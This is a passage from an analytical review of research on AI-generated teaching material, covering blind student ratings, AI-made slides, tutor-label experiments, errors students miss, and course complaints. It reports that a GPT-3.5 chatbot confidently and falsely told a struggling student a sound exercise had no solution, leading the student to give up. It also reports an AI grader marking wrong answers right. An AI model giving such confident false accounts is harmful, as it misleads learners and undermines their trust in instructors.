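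Li and colleagues credit their result to letting instructors design their own tools. But the comparison classes had no new AI tool, so the trial doesn't show whether instructor-designed tools work better than standard ones. In the Turkish comparison, teachers without the assistant could still use other AI, which would tend to shrink the difference between the groups.

Sungu suspects that generated lessons lose the teacher's personal voice and that weaker teachers are more likely to use the output unchanged. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers did not observe lessons or examine the generated material, so they can't tell whether it contained errors, bored the students, or was good material that teachers used badly.

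## How students judge the material, and what they have complained of

In the Turkish school trial, students rated their courses rather than the handouts, so their lower enjoyment is little evidence of what they thought of the generated material. To find that out, researchers have to ask about the material itself, preferably before students know who made it, since knowing may change their answers.

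### Blind ratings

Denny, Khosravi and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Trust AI-Generated Educational Content?*, collected ratings of student-written and AI-generated "code examples", each consisting of some code and a short explanation. The study took place in a first-year C programming course for about 950 engineering students at the University of Auckland. In one lab, students wrote their own examples after seeing six samples from the teaching team. The researchers prompted Codex with the same samples, using three for half of its examples and all six for the rest. They pooled its 101 examples with 886 by students. The class then reviewed the pool as part of the lab, without being told where any example came from.

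| Average rating | Students' examples | Codex's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Code is correct | 4.09 | 4.03 |
| Explanation is correct | 4.01 | 4.10 |
| Helpful | 3.91 | 3.89 |
| Overall quality | 3.94 | 3.85 |

Reviewers rated overall quality from 1 (poor) to 5 (outstanding). None of the differences is statistically significant, although the study had enough reviews (4,499, including 446 of Codex's examples) to detect quite a small one. If the reviews were independent, the gap in overall quality would be between zero and about 0.2 points in favour of the students' examples. They were not quite independent, because the same people reviewed several examples.

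The comparison is with examples that other beginners wrote as the last of four tasks in a lab. Matching those is a low standard for course material, and it does not show that Codex could replace a teacher. The teaching team's own six samples would have been a better comparison, but the students did not rate them.

It also matters whether beginners can tell if code is correct. Denny and colleagues cite earlier research on the same reviewing platform in which students' ratings correlated strongly with experts', although some students judged better than others. But they did not have an expert count the faulty examples in this pool, and at least one of Codex's seems to have been faulty. According to its explanation, the function removes every occurrence of a character from a string. When it finds the character, it shifts everything after it one place to the left and moves on to the next position,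 so it never checks the character that has just moved into the gap. Removing `l` from "hello" therefore gives "helo". The paper includes this function as a sample of Codex's output without mentioning the fault, which is easy to miss because the function works whenever the character doesn't appear twice in a row.

Each student judged one example at a time, so the ratings also can't show that Codex's examples, as a collection, were much less varied than the students'. The C keyword `double`, which declares a number with a decimal part, appeared once in Codex's 101 examples. It would have appeared about 42 times at the students' rate and about 17 times at the rate in the teachers' samples. A class that learned only from Codex's examples would have seen almost no arithmetic with decimals. Codex also kept to the teachers' format of a single short function, while some students wrote whole programs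 with comments and test cases. Fan and colleagues later found that GPT-4 also copied the form of the sample questions in its prompt.

Leinonen and colleagues found in 2023 that students rated GPT-3's explanations of code as more accurate and easier to understand than those of their classmates. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, describe a 2025 study by Er and colleagues in which students in a Java course received feedback on their assignments from either an instructor or GPT-4, without knowing which. Those with the instructor's feedback found it more useful and improved their programs more when they revised them. A model that does as well as a classmate may therefore still do worse than a teacher, although feedback on one student's program is a different task from writing an example for a whole class, and newer models have replaced GPT-4.

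### Slides from an instructor's own textbook

*AI-Generated Slides* compared generated material with that of a teacher who runs a web software development course at Aalto University and maintains its online textbook. In late 2025, the researchers gave chapters of the book to five tools and asked each for slides to fill 15 minutes of a lecture. Two of the tools, Cursor and Claude Code, are coding assistants, which are normally used to write and edit software.

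| Tool | Researchers' verdict on completeness | One of the faults they found |
|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | Very incomplete | Explained the top-level heading tag `<h1>` but no other level |
| M365 Copilot | Incomplete | Added large irrelevant pictures, several of them of birds |
| Claude | Somewhat incomplete | Left out the names of HTML tags in a list of what each tag does |
| Cursor | Complete | Put JavaScript and Svelte code side by side that did different things |
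| Claude Code | Complete | Put some content in frames that needed scrolling |

Most of these faults concern how the material teaches rather than its accuracy. The researchers rated all five tools as at least generally accurate, and one of the errors they list is debatable. They marked NotebookLM down for calling link tags "interactive", but the HTML standard classes a link with an address as interactive content. They were much more critical of missing examples. The textbook introduces a concept, shows code and then sets an exercise, while Copilot's slides sometimes referred to code from the book without showing it. NotebookLM's material introduced and motivated the topic at length, and compared HTML to the blueprint of a house.

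Tags were missing from Claude's slides because it built them as web pages and then converted them to PowerPoint. When a browser reads `<p>` in a page, it starts a new paragraph and does not display the characters, unless the author has written the angle brackets in a special code. A slide about tags can therefore lose the tags themselves, a problem a teacher could easily run into. Claude also showed both numbered and bulleted lists with bullets, which would teach beginners something false.

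The researchers conclude that coding assistants work best for making slides, but they gave the tools different tasks. They asked Claude and Copilot for a PDF or PowerPoint file, and Cursor and Claude Code for source text in Quarto, a system that turns plain text into slides. Some of the coding assistants' advantage may come from the format, because a model can write and correct plain text more easily than a finished PowerPoint file. The researchers recommend text formats for that reason. They reached the verdicts themselves, by discussion, without hiding which tool had made which slides. NotebookLM had no slide generator at the time, so they judged the pictures in its generated videos. It gained one shortly afterwards, so its low rating no longer describes what a teacher would get.

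The instructor then used the better slides in lectures. Ten parts of the course had generated slides, four from Cursor in the first two weeks and six from Claude Code after that. The instructor made the rest without AI. The instructor restyled the generated slides to match the others and often had to delete material because both assistants included too much. Students knew that some slides might be generated, but not which. After each part, they rated the slides from 1 to 7 and guessed who had made them, on a scale from 1 ("definitely human") to 7 ("definitely AI").

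The 260 ratings of the instructor's slides and the 199 ratings of the generated ones both averaged 5.1. That is a good result for the generated slides, but students rated them after an experienced teacher had edited them. The instructor also wrote code live during the lectures and added explanations. The researchers asked students to ignore this and judge the slides alone, but acknowledge that students may not have managed to. Fewer than 30 of the 88 enrolled students rated any one part, and students who had stopped coming could not rate it.

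The average guess was 3.8 for generated slides and 3.5 for the instructor's, a difference that was not significant. The researchers conclude that students couldn't reliably tell them apart, as Witsken and colleagues found with quiz and exam questions. That seems right for Claude Code, whose slides averaged 3.5, the same as the instructor's, but it is less certain for Cursor. In the first two weeks, students' guesses averaged 4.1 for Cursor's slides and about 3.6 for the instructor's. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large if the ratings were independent, but they weren't. This is also one of several comparisons that could be picked out of the data, so the gap is only weak evidence of a difference. If the difference is real, Cursor's slides may have been easier to recognise, or the researchers may have become better at imitating the instructor's style by the third week.

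Students seem to have relied on surface clues. The instructor-made set of slides they thought most likely to be AI-generated had some code that failed to display properly. The AI-generated set they were most inclined to attribute to a human covered web security and included a well-known comic strip about a boy whose name deletes a school's student records when it is typed into the database.

*AI-Generated Slides* states that generative AI could save instructors significant time, but the researchers did not measure time savings. They describe writing and refining prompts together, checking the output and correcting the style. Style rules in the first prompt made the content worse, so they styled the slides in a separate step. The tools still applied the styling inconsistently, and the instructor finished the work by hand. The instructor found it easy to delete slides, and doing so was a way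 to get to know them before the lecture. The instructor had written the textbook, and it is unknown whether this process took less time than writing slides from it would have.

### What the label changes

The lower students rated a set of slides, the more likely they were to guess that AI had made it. The correlation was weak for both the AI-generated slides (−0.28) and the instructor's (−0.24). The researchers infer that students blame poor quality on AI, and suggest that the generated slides would have scored even higher with better styling. Students may also have marked slides down because they suspected AI had made them.

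Experiments that control the label show this second effect, at least for feedback. Vu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Nazaretsky and colleagues, who asked students to rate feedback from people and from AI before and after revealing which was which. Students rated the AI feedback lower once they knew, especially on how genuine it seemed. Other experiments attached different labels to the same feedback. People who believed the provider was an AI trusted it more in one experiment and less in another. The label did not consistently change what people thought of the feedback itself in either experiment.

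Vu and colleagues ran an experiment with 27 students in introductory computer science courses. Each student had two tutoring sessions by text chat, in which they explained in plain English what some Python code did. The researchers told them that one tutor was a human and the other an AI, but the same person replied in both sessions and followed the same protocol. The main difference between the sessions was therefore who the students believed was tutoring them.

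Students liked both tutors and reported few consistent differences in the value of the feedback. Median ratings for enjoyment and connection to the tutor were higher when the tutor was labelled human, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons. With 27 students, a moderate effect could easily go undetected. In the interviews, students often doubted that an AI could care about them, and some found its praise artificial, although a person had typed it.

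Some students worked harder because a human tutor was there, but others felt under pressure not to make mistakes or ask too many questions. Students also said they wrote more casually to the tutor they thought was human and more explicitly to the one they thought was an AI. More explicit messages could help a real forum assistant, which has only the student's message and the course documents to work from.

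### Whether students notice mistakes

Student ratings are a poor check on quality if students can't see what is wrong with the material. In *From Passive Watching to Active Learning*, Bodonhelyi, Thaqi and colleagues (2025) tested SAM, a GPT-4o assistant that answers questions while someone watches a recorded lecture. In their main study, 42 people used it during a 28-minute introduction to neural networks. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, so they were not taking a course or facing an exam.

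Two machine learning experts judged 97.6% of SAM's 248 answers factually correct, leaving six that were wrong. Users never pointed out an error in their messages to SAM. Bodonhelyi and colleagues think it likely that users did not realise the false statements were false, which is plausible, since people ask about things they don't understand. But with only six wrong answers, users had few errors to object to. Even if they had a 30% chance of objecting to each one, all six would have passed without comment about 12% of the time. A user may also notice a mistake and ask a different question instead of pointing it out.

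The user survey is no more informative. When asked whether SAM had given incorrect answers, 23 users said never, 15 had not noticed, two said occasionally and two said frequently. Most of the 23 were probably right, because at most six people can have received a wrong answer. The two who said "frequently" may have counted answers that were true but did not address the question, which the experts also saw. For example, SAM once gave a general explanation of matrix indices to someone who wanted to know what they meant in a neural network.

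Rahe and Maalej (2025), in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, deliberately chose a task that their chatbot would usually get wrong, which gave them more chances to see how students react to errors. In late 2023, they gave 37 beginners at the University of Hamburg a Java class called `Dog` with a hidden fault. One method could crash by using a null reference, which points to no object. The students had to write code that caused the crash, then repair the class. They could ask a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and software tested each attempt immediately.

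The chatbot offered 80 solutions to the first part, of which 8.8% were correct. The test software reported the mistakes, so students didn't have to spot them. Many still kept asking the chatbot for solutions. About three-quarters of the 23 students who used it asked for a complete solution at some point. When a student submitted new code after an exchange with the chatbot, it was identical in meaning to the generated code in 54.3% of cases. The most common pattern was to submit a wrong answer, ask the chatbot for code, and submit another wrong answer. Two students each asked for a fix 13 times. In the whole experiment, students sent only two messages asking the chatbot to explain an answer that had turned out to be wrong.

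After one student had failed several times to solve an exercise, the chatbot replied that the faulty class had nothing wrong with it, so the exercise had no solution. The student concluded that the researchers had set an impossible task as some kind of psychological trick, and left. The exercise was sound, and most of the other students solved it. Rahe and Maalej point out that a confident chatbot may persuade a struggling beginner to trust it over the instructor. This happened to one person, but a teacher whose exercises sometimes contain errors should expect to see it more often, because the student's suspicion would be reasonable.

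Another student lost nine minutes over a correct answer because the chatbot had declared its method `static`, a Java keyword that the class had not yet learned and that the test software did not accept. The student passed on the error message, and the chatbot removed the word. But the student copied only the body of the new method and left the old first line, which still contained `static`, so it looked to the student as if the chatbot had failed again. This illustrates the worry about untaught syntax, since an experienced programmer would have found the leftover keyword at once.

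A current model would probably solve the `Dog` exercise, so students today should see this kind of failure much less often, but that doesn't make them better at handling one. The test software in Hamburg warned students that something was wrong, but they would get no such warning about a false sentence on a slide.

The most harmful mistakes may be the ones that please students, because a student who has been told they are right has little reason to read the feedback. Vu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Li and colleagues (not the group that ran the trial at 19 universities) of an AI grader that marked students' explanations of code and was sometimes wrong. When it marked a wrong answer as right, students learned less, largely because they did not notice the error.

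### Complaints from real courses

Students often notice and complain about signs of how the material was made. In November 2025, the Guardian reported on a coding module at the University of Staffordshire, taken by 41 students on a government-funded apprenticeship programme. Students had concluded that AI had generated much of the teaching, including the slides and the voiceover that read them out. They pointed to odd file names, text only partly changed from American to British spelling, and shallow content that sometimes referred to American law for no clear reason. In one video, the voiceover's British accent changed to a Spanish one for about half a minute and then changed back.

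The newspaper also ran some of the materials through two AI detectors, which rated several as very likely to be AI-generated. Such detectors can mistake human writing for generated text, and the accent is much stronger evidence. The students objected during a lecture and to the university, but the course kept using the material. They complained partly that this was unfair, because they risked being thrown out if they handed in generated work themselves. The university replied that the course had maintained its academic standards and learning outcomes, and that AI tools could support preparation but did not replace academic expertise.

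That reply doesn't settle whether anyone had checked the material. The changed spellings suggest that someone had edited the text, but anyone who listened to the whole recording would surely have noticed the accent. The case is therefore fairly good evidence of poor checking, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because the students mainly objected that the content was generic and produced by a machine. A newspaper report can't show whether they learned less or only felt cheated.

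Students on a programming course at Aalto also had lectures with generated slides, but they rated them as highly as the instructor's own. The instructor had told them in advance that some slides might be generated, had cut and corrected those slides, and wrote code in front of them during the lectures. At Staffordshire, students worked out for themselves that material was generated, as the Auckland students might have done with forum replies that seemed to come from a classmate. The Aalto and Staffordshire courses differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered most.

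In a blog post widely read in November 2026, a computing student complained of generated assignments and late corrections. The post is one person's account and doesn't include the teachers' side. Teachers have always had to correct assignments after releasing them, and the human-written problems that Alkafaween and colleagues took from a real course contained ambiguities too.

The complaint is still believable. When Jacobs and colleagues tested generated exercises, only 74% were both solvable and correctly tested, even after automatic repair. A teacher who set five such exercises without checking them would have about a 78% chance of including at least one faulty one. Newer models should do better, but the harm a fault does depends on when someone finds it. If 100 students each spend an hour trying to satisfy a test that contradicts the instructions, the class loses 100 hours, and a later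 correction doesn't help students who have already handed in the work. The teacher could probably have found the problem by solving the exercise before releasing it. Studies that count faulty exercises don't measure the time students lose to them.

Neither case can show how common such courses are. Journalists and readers pick out the worst examples, and a course in which the teacher fixes every draft never gets reported. Students also fail to recognize much generated material, as they did at Aalto, so complaints leave out cases where it was well made or its errors were hard to see. Some complaints will also be about human work. At Aalto, a display fault seems to have made students more inclined to suspect AI in one set of the instructor's own slides. A better estimate would need a random sample of courses, with teachers' records of what they generated and how they checked it.
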